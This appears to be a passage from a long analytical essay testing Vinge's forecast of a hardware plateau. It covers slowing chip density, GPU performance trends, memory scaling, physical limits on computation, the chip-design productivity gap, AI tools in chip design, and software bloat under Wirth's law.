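In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues measured inventiveness in several industries by research productivity. They defined this as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. For chips, they took the growth rate from Moore's law and treated it as constant. To count researchers, they divided the total research spending of the main semiconductor companies and equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries would not be counted as more research.

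"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year, or by half every ten years. Moore's law held only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

At one doubling every two years, the period contains between 21 and 22 doublings, so each needed about 14% more research than the one before. If companies stopped increasing their research effort, a doubling that now takes two years would be followed by doublings of roughly 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 years, and the sixth in the series would take nearly four. Progress would keep slowing without ever reaching a ceiling, whereas on the logistic curve growth dies away within a few decades.

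The exact figure is uncertain for several reasons. Chip companies also research things other than density, such as power consumption and new types of chip, which became more important after Dennard scaling failed. Counting all the research but only the gains in density makes researchers seem less productive than they are. Competing firms also repeat each other's work in secret, and a profession that grows 18-fold probably can't keep the same average level of talent. On the other hand, density growth was already slowing by 2014, so treating it as constant hides some of the decline.

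A deeper objection is that the study measures progress in percentages. An engineer in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than an engineer in 1971 did, and only the percentage gain per engineer had dropped. But Moore's law describes percentage growth, so the study's measure is the right one for asking what it takes to keep the law going. The best-known outside criticism, by the writer Alexey Guzey, is mostly about how Bloom and his co-authors measured productivity across the whole economy. It has little bearing on chips, where density is easy to measure.

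The study makes Vinge's first cause more precise. Engineers kept finding new ideas between 1971 and 2014, but the ideas became more expensive, and a plateau could come from companies no longer paying for them. Rising research effort alone is weak evidence that a plateau is near, because effort also rose during four decades of rapid growth. Rising effort with slowing density growth would be stronger evidence.

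### Process nodes and transistor counts in 2026

Recent progress in chip manufacturing appears to be slowing. TSMC began volume production at its 7 nm node in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm in late 2022 and at 2 nm in late 2025. The gaps between nodes have grown from two years to three, and the company has planned the next full node, A14, for 2028. The improvement from each node is also shrinking. TSMC expects A14 to fit slightly over 20% more logic circuitry into a given area than its 2 nm node, whereas the pace of Moore's law would bring an increase of more than 180% in three years. A16, an intermediate node that supplies power from the back of the chip, increases density by at most 10%.

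Laboratory prototypes show a similar slowdown. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology that fits almost 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized piece of silicon. According to Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, that is nearly twice the density of the 2 nm prototype IBM announced in 2021, so density took five years to nearly double. IBM achieved the increase by stacking transistors vertically, and expects products in about five years at the earliest.

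Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the large chip makers, publishes a roadmap of the nodes it expects. The 2026 edition goes down to 0.3 nm in 2038 (Shilov, 2026, *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*). From the 0.7 nm node on, imec expects transistors to be stacked in pairs, one above the other. If each node name keeps shrinking to about 0.7 of the previous one, the roadmap contains about five more generations after 2 nm, one every two and a half years. In 2022 imec expected to reach 0.3 nm in 2034, so the date has slipped by four years in four years.

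Finished processors have fallen behind Moore's law too, though by less than the nodes, because a manufacturer can also add silicon. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) used a new database that he built with colleagues at MIT to compare the average transistor count of general-purpose processors in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a doubling every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Transistor counts still doubled every two years on average between the 4004 and the chips of 2021, but a fifty-year average can hide a slowdown near the end.

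The cost per transistor was flat from about 2012 and is now probably rising. Engineers still invent new kinds of transistor, but each one takes longer to arrive, adds less density and no longer lowers the cost. This fits the finding that research has become less productive.

### How fast Nvidia's processors improve

Performance has followed a different pattern. The most detailed study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), covers the specifications of 102 chips that Nvidia released for data centres up to 2025. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units. Nvidia first built them for computer graphics and now sells most of them for AI. For each specification, the researchers fitted an exponential trend to the data from all the chips.

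| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 62% | 1.4 years |
| 32-bit calculations per second | 51% | 1.7 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 23% | 3.4 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.0 years |
| Power consumption | 5% | 15 years |

Calculating with 16-bit numbers is less precise than with 32-bit numbers, but it takes less circuitry and is accurate enough for most AI work. The speed of chips at 16-bit calculation has doubled every 1.4 years, which is faster than Moore's law. The speed of each year's best chip has grown even faster, by 69% a year, only a little below the rate for Intel's desktop processors in the late 1990s, when Dennard scaling still held. But part of the gain comes from using more power. The first chip in the series, from 2007, used 171 watts, and the top model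 of 2025 uses 1,100.

Epoch AI's older studies found much slower progress. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate equivalent to about 35% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Epoch AI included about 170 devices from many companies, and gave rarely used ones as much weight as the chips that dominate the market. It also kept ordinary arithmetic units and Tensor Cores in separate series, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues counted whichever was faster, reasoning that both kinds of unit compete for the same space on the chip.

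The second choice makes a large difference. By their account, the arrival of 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017 raised performance roughly tenfold. Growth of 62% a year for 18 years multiplies performance about 6,000 times. Without that tenfold gain, the increase would be about 600 times, or 43% a year, which is much closer to Epoch AI's rate. Both rates are reasonable descriptions of the past, but the lower one is a safer guide to the future unless designers are likely to invent something as good as the Tensor Core every decade or two.

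The gap is smaller for performance per dollar. Del Sozzo and colleagues found growth of 41% a year for 16-bit calculation, against 30% in Epoch AI's earlier work and 49% in its estimate for the years since 2023. Del Sozzo and colleagues did not correct for inflation. Without that correction, Epoch AI's latest estimate falls to 45%, so the two groups now roughly agree. Comparing single chips gives about the same rate. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016 but delivers 37 times the performance per dollar, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

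Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has shown a chart with a much higher figure, a thousandfold gain in eight years. The chart starts with 16-bit calculations and ends with 4-bit ones, and the figure for the last chip includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so the shorter numbers account for a factor of four and skipping zeros for another factor of two. The remaining gain of about 130 times is still impressive, but chips can't keep getting faster by using shorter numbers when only four bits are left.

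Some of the progress in AI chips also left other users worse off. Scientists who simulate the weather or the behaviour of molecules often need 64-bit precision. On Nvidia's top chips, 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, because the company has given the chip space to AI arithmetic. The best AMD chip of 2025 was about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit work. The fall at Nvidia reflects a change in what manufacturers build, though a scientist who followed only Nvidia's products might conclude that hardware had passed its peak.

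### Did simple, regular structures last longest?

Vinge expected simple, regular hardware such as memory and signal-processing circuits to keep improving longest. This forecast helps test what causes a plateau, because it should hold if the limit is people's ability to handle complexity.

Vinge's forecast was right about arithmetic hardware. A Tensor Core is a grid of identical multipliers and adders, similar to the signal-processing circuits he had in mind, and chips with many of these grids have improved faster than any other kind of processor.

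It was wrong about most kinds of memory. The memory on a processor, called SRAM, is about as regular as a circuit can be, yet it was among the first parts to stop shrinking. When TSMC moved from 5 nm to N3E, the main version of its 3 nm node, logic circuits became about 1.6 times as dense, but the high-density SRAM cell stayed at 0.021 square micrometres. An SRAM cell holds its bit reliably only if its transistors are well matched, and tiny transistors differ from one another by chance. Dennard and colleagues warned in 2006 that further shrinking would make this problem worse. Because a chip with hundreds of millions of cells needs nearly all of them to work, the worst cells limit how small the design can be.

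DRAM, a computer's main memory, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2024 that DRAM density had only doubled in ten years, after growing about a hundredfold per decade in its best period. Manufacturers have compensated by stacking DRAM chips and placing the stacks next to the processor. In 2016 this more than doubled the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's best data-centre chip, but the stacks are expensive. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, memory capacity per dollar has grown by only 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 8%. At these rates, the amount of memory a dollar buys doubles only every eight years, compared with every two years for 16-bit arithmetic.

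Growth in the data density of magnetic disks has also "slowed to a crawl", according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article by Volkan Gurses. The exception is flash memory, which stores data in phones and laptops. Its manufacturers stopped shrinking the cells and began stacking them, and their chips now have more than 300 layers. The regular structure of the chips helped, because one manufacturing step can form the same feature in many layers at once.

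Vinge's forecast overlooked a disadvantage of regular structures. If one repeated cell makes up most of a chip and that cell can't shrink, the chip can barely improve. Designers of a processor can rearrange its many parts when one of them stops improving. The early stagnation of memory is therefore evidence against complexity as the main limit on hardware so far. It suggests physical limits on particular devices instead, which can stop simple designs as easily as complex ones.

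### How far away the physical limits are

These limits apply to particular devices, and the limits on computing in general are much further away. Markov (2014) judged in *Limits to computation*, a review for *Nature*, that several fundamental limits are still loose enough to leave room for new technologies. Ambinder reported in *What's really limiting advances in computer tech* that a reviewer at Ars Technica concluded from Markov's paper that "the greatest limitation we face is human cleverness". This is close to Vinge's first cause, but it is a journalist's impression, not a research result.

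The gap between present technology and the theoretical maximum is widest for speed, at about 35 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) according to Newsroom America's summary. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that maximum in 2000 by working out what a one-kilogram computer could do if it used all the energy in its mass. No one knows how to build such a machine, so the figure is almost no help in predicting progress over the coming decades.

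The energy limit is closer and more useful. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A transistor in a modern chip uses on the order of a femtojoule (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per switch, according to Physics World. That is about 350,000 times the minimum, consistent with the gap of just under six orders of magnitude in Gurses's article.

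A factor of 350,000 is between 18 and 19 doublings, but an ordinary computer could not use all of them. At Landauer's minimum, heat would flip bits constantly. The chance that heat supplies an energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT), so an error rate of one in 10²⁰ requires about 46 kT, or 66 times the minimum. This leaves a factor of about 5,000, or twelve doublings. Operations per joule have doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, and at that pace twelve doublings would take a little over thirty years. The energy spent on moving data would probably slow this improvement well before then.

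Engineers may be able to get around Landauer's limit, because it applies only to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards, and could in principle use as little energy as its designers wanted. Erik DeBenedictis told the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that many respected scientists thought this was feasible but challenging (*Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, 2014).

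Others have come close to the limit with very cold devices. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that can flip using about five times the minimum energy. But it works at −269 °C, about 4 degrees above absolute zero, and the energy needed for cooling takes away much of its advantage over today's chips. Landauer's minimum at that temperature is only about 1/75 of the minimum at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. Adding that joule to the work brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum, and real refrigerators need many times more energy.

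## Chip design and the limit on manageable complexity

Even if physics and research budgets allow a chip with a hundred billion transistors, engineers still have to decide what to do with them and check that the result works. In 1993 Vinge expected the difficulty of doing this to make hardware performance level off in the early 2000s. The chip industry had the same worry and published growth rates for the problem, so this part of the plateau scenario is easier to test than most.

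### How engineers design a chip

Five steps lead from an idea to the drawing that goes to the factory.

1. *Specification.* People decide what the chip must do, how fast it must be and how much power it may use. They also decide which tasks to build into circuits and which to leave to software.
2. *Logic description.* Engineers describe the chip in text that looks much like a computer program. The text sets out how data move between small stores on each tick of the clock.
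3. *Synthesis.* A program translates the text into logic gates, circuits of a few transistors each that combine ones and zeros.
4. *Layout.* Programs choose a position for every gate and a route for every wire. Engineers often place the largest blocks themselves and step in where signals arrive too late.
5. *Verification.* Engineers check that the design does what the specification requires, mostly by running tests on a simulated chip. In practice they do this throughout the other steps.

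Synthesis saves engineers from having to draw logic gates themselves, as they once did. It turns one line of text that adds two 32-bit numbers into about 160 gates in the simplest arrangement, or about 640 transistors at a common conversion of four per gate.

Verification is much harder to automate. The same adder has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a simulator that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Most circuits also have memory, and each stored bit doubles the number of possible states. Engineers therefore test a sample, or prove mathematically that small parts are correct. They also avoid circuits they can't check. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) gives the rule as "Do not design what the simulator cannot simulate", which applies even if the circuit would work.

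### The design productivity gap

William Spencer headed SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers, where his job was to keep Moore's law going. He saw no physical barrier to silicon transistors before 2010, but he was unsure whether anyone could design a logic chip with 100 million of them. This was almost exactly the scenario Vinge described in 1993.

The figures behind the worry appear in the 1997 edition of SIA's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a forecast by the American industry's trade association. The number of transistors on leading chips was growing by 58% a year, and the number that one designer could handle in a year by only 21%. The difference between the two rates became known as the design productivity gap. If both had continued for ten years, chips would have become 97 times as complex and designers 6.7 times as productive. Design teams would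 have had to grow by a factor of

(1.58 / 1.21)¹⁰ ≈ 14

so a chip that took 20 designers in 1997 would have had a successor that needed about 290 in 2007. SIA considered teams of more than 250 to 300 people inefficient and hard to manage, and noted that large software projects had run into similar limits. Its working group agreed that "a crisis is approaching".

The size of the crisis depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. Spencer used about 60% for manufacturing capability and 20% for design productivity, but Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, put the growth in manufacturing capability at only about 40%.

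| Source | Growth of chips per year | Growth of designer productivity per year | Gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 58% | 21% | 14-fold |
| Spencer and Seitz | 60% | 20% | 18-fold |
| Foster | 40% | 20% | 5-fold |

Growth of 58% a year means a doubling every eighteen months. Over the long run, transistor counts have grown by about 40% a year, which means a doubling about every two years. So part of the predicted gap came from projecting an unusually fast period into the future. But even a five-fold gap would have been serious. If teams had stopped growing and productivity had risen by 21% a year, chip complexity would have doubled only every 3.6 years.

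### What narrowed the gap

Foster, now chief scientist for verification at Siemens, which sells chip design software, concluded in 2013 that the industry "never felt the effects". The most detailed account of why comes from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which succeeded the American roadmap. For the ITRS's *Design* (2001), the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many logic gates one designer could complete in a year and which innovation had brought each increase.

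| Year | Innovation | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house programs for placing gates and routing wires | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who handle several design steps | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Synthesis and layout programs in one suite | 91,000 |

Productivity rose 23-fold in eleven years, or 32.8% a year. Reuse contributed a factor of about six, and everything else a factor of just under four. The table leaves out the original gain from synthesis because it starts in the year engineers began writing logic as text for synthesis.

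According to ITRS, these innovations cut the cost of designing a chip for a handheld computer from $342 million to $15 million. The lower figure is based on a chip with 3 million gates that would take one designer 33 years, at roughly $460,000 a year for each designer and the necessary software. The higher figure is mostly hypothetical, since hardly anyone would have paid that much. Without the new methods, companies would have made simpler chips, which is probably how a limit on complexity would appear.

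These productivity estimates are rough. A Japanese working group put productivity in 1999 at 6 to 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure, depending on whether it counted reused logic. An engineer who copies a finished processor into a new chip can add a million gates without designing any of them, so her measured productivity depends on whether those gates count. This may partly explain the difference between the claimed growth of 32.8% and SIA's 21%.

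Reuse became a business in which companies such as Arm design processors and license them to other chip makers, which once had to design these blocks themselves. Design & Reuse's *Out of the Verification Crisis* credits this trade and better design programs with averting the crisis. Reuse alone would not have been enough. In 1997 SIA set a target of raising the reused share of a chip from 40% to 90% by 2012, which would have cut the newly designed share from 60% to 10%, a factor of six. At SIA's rates, the gap would have widened 55-fold over the same fifteen years.

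Regular layouts reduced the work further. If a chip has 50 billion transistors but consists of 100 copies of one core, its engineers have to design only 500 million of them, plus the connections. Memory is even more repetitive. When designers can't produce enough new logic to fill a chip, they can fill the rest with memory. ITRS modelled how the mix would shift if productivity grew by only 42% with each process node. Productivity would have had to double with each node for designers to remain free to choose the mix. Transistor counts therefore exaggerate how fast design work grows. The forecasts compared designers' output with those counts, which made the gap look worse than it was.

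Larger teams contributed less than was expected in 1997. According to Siemens' *Out of the verification crisis*, the average project's peak number of design engineers rose 32% between 2007 and 2020, or about 2% a year, and its peak number of verification engineers rose 143%, or about 7% a year. SIA had calculated that teams would need to grow by 30% a year, which would have made them more than thirty times as large after thirteen years.

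### What design costs now

Design still got more expensive. The best-known estimates come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS). Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Chips At 3nm And Beyond* lists IBS's estimated design costs as $222 million for a 7 nm chip, $436 million at 5 nm and $650 million at 3 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an IBS estimate of $725 million for a fairly large 2 nm chip.

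These numbers deserve some suspicion. In 2018 IBS estimated that a 5 nm chip would cost $542 million to design, about a quarter more than the figure above. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost* says that if this were right, probably only two or three such chips would exist. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* agrees that design is expensive but says the commonly quoted figures are far too high. The 2 nm design estimate also includes about $314 million, more than two-fifths of the total, for software to run on the chip, and another $154 million for verification.

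Design costs would rise whether hardware was reaching a plateau or still improving, because a more capable chip normally takes more work to design. The test is whether sales can cover those costs. A design cost of $725 million adds $72.50 to each chip if ten million are sold, but $7,250 if only 100,000 are. At the higher figure, a company that makes specialised equipment in small numbers will stay with an older node, while the makers of phones and AI processors keep moving to newer ones. Complexity can therefore limit which companies use the newest technology long before it stops anyone from developing it.

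Verification's share of project time has barely changed. SIA put it at between a third and a half of the design process in 1997. Siemens' *The 2018 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found an average of 53%, much the same as in 2012, and the 2026 survey again found roughly half. If checking had become unmanageable, its share should have kept growing. But total effort can grow even when the share doesn't, and the 143% rise in verification engineers shows that companies kept the share constant partly by hiring.

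Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. First-silicon success means that the first version from the factory was good enough to go into production. The other projects had to correct their designs and manufacture them again, which takes months and requires a new set of the masks used to print the circuit.

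The drop between those two years looks real, but its meaning is less certain. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on custom chips, according to Siemens, so the 5% represents about 16 people. Makers of processors and AI chips took part in especially large numbers. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the company began recruiting participants differently in 2024, so older results are not directly comparable. This weakens the claim in Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) that success had fallen to its lowest level in two decades. Siemens also sells verification software, so it benefits when customers worry about verification.

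Foster, who presented the results, doubts that there is a single cause. Ordinary logic errors are still common, but respondents also blamed firmware (the software built into the chip), security, power and timing. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes chips that fail even though every block is correct, because the blocks and the software interact in ways that nobody tested. This is close to the complexity problem Vinge had in mind. But a boom in AI chips could produce the same result. When margins are very high, a company may prefer to manufacture an imperfect version early and fix it later, and many of the designers will be new to the work.

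### AI in chip design

AI has recently taken over chip design tasks that older programs could not do. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes neural networks that improve one step from agents that run many steps and react to the results.

The most disputed example is a method from Google, later named AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021. A neural network places the large blocks of a chip one at a time. Once the layout is finished, the network receives a score based on how long and how crowded the wires are, and over many attempts it learns to place blocks better. The paper reported layouts at least as good as those of human experts, produced in under six hours instead of months.

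Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that it generally did worse than simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Igor Markov, who had reviewed the physical limits of computing in 2014, also argued that the paper's evidence did not support its claims. The Google researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had used far less computing power and had not trained the network on other chips first, although learning from earlier designs was the point of the method. They added that Google had used the method for several generations of its AI chips. *Nature* investigated and did not retract the paper.

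Google's use of the method is good evidence that it works there, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives, because outsiders can't repeat the comparison on Google's private designs. Placing blocks is also a small part of designing a chip. Verification takes half of a project's time, so a program that did everything else instantly would only halve the total.

In May 2025 Google presented AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version and builds on the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming AI chip. The gain was modest, because the ordinary synthesis program would have removed the same bits later. AlphaEvolve improved the software on these chips more, making a central routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23%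 faster.

By 2026, agents could carry a small chip design through the whole process. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. Within twelve hours, working on its own, the agent wrote the logic, built the tests, fixed the errors and produced several versions of a layout ready for manufacture. The design runs at 1.48 GHz and performs about as well as a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. Two months later, the same team reported that an agent had built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. *CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for such research, lists this result.

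The processor is a square 70 micrometres wide, so more than 20,000 copies would fit on a square centimetre. It also follows RISC-V, an open standard with many published designs to learn from. A large commercial chip has far more interacting parts, and the 2026 survey found those interactions the hardest thing to get right. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents did the detailed design and verification of improvements to another RISC-V processor and measured each version on a reprogrammable chip. A person still set the goals, suggested directions and approved the work.

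Commercial use has started but is limited. The three big vendors of design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now offer agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that these "all answer to older tools". The established programs still do the synthesis and layout and check the result, so an agent's mistaken suggestion has to pass their checks. In Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants reported using AI for verification beyond trials, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated.

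Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article written from an investor's point of view, reports that OpenAI and Broadcom had their Jalapeño chip ready for manufacture after about nine months, instead of the usual 18 to 24. One fast project isn't enough to tell how much time AI saved, since Broadcom has long experience and plenty of finished blocks to reuse. The article also reports that the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on design labour, which gives companies a strong reason to automate more of the work. Agents went from single design steps to a complete small processor within a few years, and it is hard to see why progress would stop there.

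### Has complexity slowed hardware?

Complexity has delayed individual chips. Most projects in the 2026 survey were behind schedule, and nearly all had to manufacture their chip more than once. But a constant delay doesn't slow growth. If every chip comes out a year late, the growth curve shifts by a year and the doubling time stays the same. Only a delay that gets longer with each generation reduces the growth rate. If the delay grew by three months each generation, for example, a doubling time of 24 months would become 27. The fall in first-silicon success since 2024 could be the start of such a trend, but two surveys are too few to tell.

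Transistor density is growing more slowly because manufacturing has become harder, not because of limits in chip design. New process nodes now arrive three years apart and bring smaller gains. If design were holding hardware back, new nodes would be available while chip makers were still struggling to use the old ones.

Heat, rather than complexity, stopped clock speeds from rising in the early 2000s. Heat limits simple circuits as well as complicated ones, and no maker of simpler processors went on doubling clock speed, as one could have done if complexity had been the obstacle. Transistor counts kept rising, and by 2021 a leading chip had 540 times the 100 million transistors that Spencer had doubted anyone could design. Still, an observer in the early 2000s had good reason to believe Vinge's explanation. Just as clock speeds were levelling off, ITRS called the cost of design "the greatest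 threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap", and ITRS's *Design* (2007) repeated the warning.

Complexity did influence how designers used those transistors. Copying a core takes much less work than designing one twice as powerful, so the move to several cores helped overstretched design teams as well as keeping chips within their power budget. Filling space with memory also saved design work, though it is less useful now that memory cells have almost stopped shrinking. Chips probably lost some of the performance that better designs could have delivered, but no one has measured how much. But the levelling that Vinge predicted for the early 2000s depended on engineers failing to automate design, and they had already automated enough of it to keep up.

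## Software bloat before and during the memory shortage of 2026

Vinge's second possible cause of a plateau was a limit on the complexity that programmers can manage. Such a limit should show in ordinary programs, and the first symptom on his April 2005 list was that software would become increasingly bloated, with less and less payoff. People have complained about bloat since the early days of personal computers, but they had little chance to see what would happen to it if hardware stopped getting cheaper. They got that chance in 2026, after the price of memory rose more than fourfold in a year.

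### Wirth's law

The Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth made the classic complaint about software bloat in *A Plea for Lean Software* in February 1995. He wrote that about 25 years earlier, a text editor could fit into 8,000 bytes of memory and a compiler into 32,000. The editors of 1995 needed 100 times as much memory and were no faster, although their basic job was still to insert, delete and move text. Wirth thought that only a thousandfold improvement in hardware kept the new software usable.

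Wirth offered two laws to describe this, "with a touch of humor". The first, which he credited to Parkinson, is that software expands to fill the available memory. The second is that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. He credited this one to Martin Reiser, who had made the point in the preface to a 1991 guide to Oberon, an operating system Wirth had helped to write, but it became known as Wirth's law. Speakers at computing conferences in the 1990s put it more briefly as "what Andy giveth, Bill taketh away", referring to Andy Grove of Intel and Bill Gates of Microsoft. Grove himself had nearly the opposite complaint, that Microsoft was too slow to use what Intel's chips could do.

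The two laws imply different outcomes in a hardware plateau. If software fills whatever memory people have, it should stop growing when memory does, but if it gets slower regardless of the hardware, it should keep getting slower after the hardware stalls, and users would notice at once.

Taken literally, Reiser's law can't have held for long. If software had outrun hardware by just 10% a year since 1995, a task that took one second then would take about 19 seconds today. But the law has held for some programs over some periods. In 2008 Randall Kennedy of *InfoWorld* ran the same script of office tasks on a typical 2000 PC with Office 2000 and a typical 2007 PC with Office 2007. The newer software used over 12 times as much memory and put almost three times the load on the processor, and the newer PC took twice as long to finish. A twelvefold increase in seven years means that memory use doubled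 about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law, so Kennedy's memory result also fits Parkinson's version.

Kennedy's method is good because it keeps the task the same. Size alone is a poor measure of bloat, since some growth is justified. A full image on a common mid-1990s screen, with 1,024 by 768 pixels and one byte per pixel, took 0.8 megabytes. A full image on a 4K screen with four bytes per pixel takes 33 megabytes, about 42 times as much, but the picture is much better.

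Wirth tried to show that software could be smaller. He and Jürg Gutknecht wrote Oberon from scratch in three years, and its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200,000 bytes. In the basic system, people worked only with text. Wirth considered pictures and icons "cute but not essential", but most computer buyers evidently disagreed. Oberon is good evidence of how small a useful system can be, but it does little to show that the extra size of other systems had no benefit.

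### Where the extra memory goes

According to Wirth, software companies add almost any feature that users ask for and build them all into one large program. Each customer then pays for every feature but uses very few. This is less wasteful if different customers use different features. In a program with 100 million users, a feature that only 2% need is still useful to two million people, even if it looks like bloat to the rest.

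Wirth thought time pressure was probably the main cause of software bloat. The first version of a complicated program is nearly always clumsy, and it becomes simple only after several redesigns. Companies rarely pay for those redesigns, and programmers patch the clumsy version instead, because the first product on the market tends to beat a better one that arrives later.

Layers of abstraction add to the bloat. Hardly any program today controls the hardware directly. When someone clicks a button, the click may pass through the operating system, a browser engine and a library of ready-made interface parts before it reaches the program's own code. Each layer saves programmers from thinking about the one below, but it is also more general than any single program needs, which creates extra work. These increases multiply across layers, so if each of five layers doubled the work, the computer would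 do 32 times as much as necessary.

Many chat programs go further and include a whole browser. Their developers use Electron, a framework that packages a program written as web pages with its own copy of Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based. This lets one team write a single program for Windows, Mac and Linux, but a person who opens three such programs has three browsers in memory in addition to their usual web browser. Oberon never kept more than one copy of a module in memory, and Wirth listed this rule among the reasons for the system's economy.

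Programmers knowingly trade performance for other qualities. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, Leiserson (2018) lists a dozen qualities that matter more than speed, including correctness, reliability and compatibility. He calls performance "the currency of computing" because programmers can trade it for these qualities.

### From seven hours to half a second

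Usually nobody knows how much faster a program could run, because nobody has written the fast version. *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) compared slow and fast programs for one task, multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes roughly 137 billion operations. The obvious program in Python, a popular and convenient language, took about seven hours. The fully tuned program took under half a second, more than 50,000 times as fast.

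Lecture slides from FastCode (2024) go through the same example with slightly different timings. In the slides, the Python version takes just under six hours, and the first four improvements remove nearly all of that time.

| Version | Seconds | Speedup over previous version | Share of the computer's peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
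| C, loops reordered | 178 | 6.5 | 0.093% |
| C, compiler optimisation switched on | 55 | 3.3 | 0.3% |

The first two gains come from the choice of language, as slides from UC Riverside explain. Python code is run by an interpreter, a program that reads each instruction and works out what to do as the code runs. The interpreter repeats this on each of the 69 billion passes through the innermost loop. Java uses an intermediate code that the computer turns into machine instructions while the program runs. A C compiler produces the machine instructions before the program runs.

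The reordered version does the same arithmetic. A processor fetches numbers from memory in blocks, usually of eight. In the original order, the innermost loop moves down a column of the second table, where neighbouring entries are far apart in memory, so the program uses only one number from each block. Swapping two of the loops makes the innermost loop move along rows instead, so the program uses all eight. The last step in the table is an option that makes the compiler do more optimization. Changing languages, swapping the loops and setting this option together make the program 385 times as fast as it was in Python.

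Reducing the running time from 55 seconds to half a second takes expertise. The programmer has to divide the work among all the processor's cores, split the tables into pieces that fit in its small, fast memory, and use special instructions that handle several numbers at once. The resulting code is longer, harder to read and suited to one family of processors.

Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would take about 31 years to provide a 50,000-fold gain. Few programs have that much to gain from better code, since most do less regular work than multiplying large tables. Even in Python, people who need to multiply large tables normally call a library that experts have already tuned. Leiserson and colleagues expect improvements in software to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, but they see them as a main source of speed once transistors stop shrinking.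 If so, programmers could keep making software faster for some years after a hardware plateau by improving today's inefficient code.

### When waste pays

Early programmers had to write efficient programs. The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and according to lecture slides from MIT (2024), many programs of the period would not fit into their machines without intensive tuning. Most programs fit today, so developers can weigh the cost of tuning against the cost of more hardware.

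Suppose a company runs a program on 100 servers and could reduce its memory use by one gigabyte on each. In mid-2025, memory for ordinary PCs cost about $3 a gigabyte in shops, and an American programmer cost an employer roughly $100 an hour. Server memory costs more, but at $3 a gigabyte the company would save $300, enough to pay for three hours of a programmer's work. Almost no one can find and safely remove a gigabyte of waste from a large program in that time.

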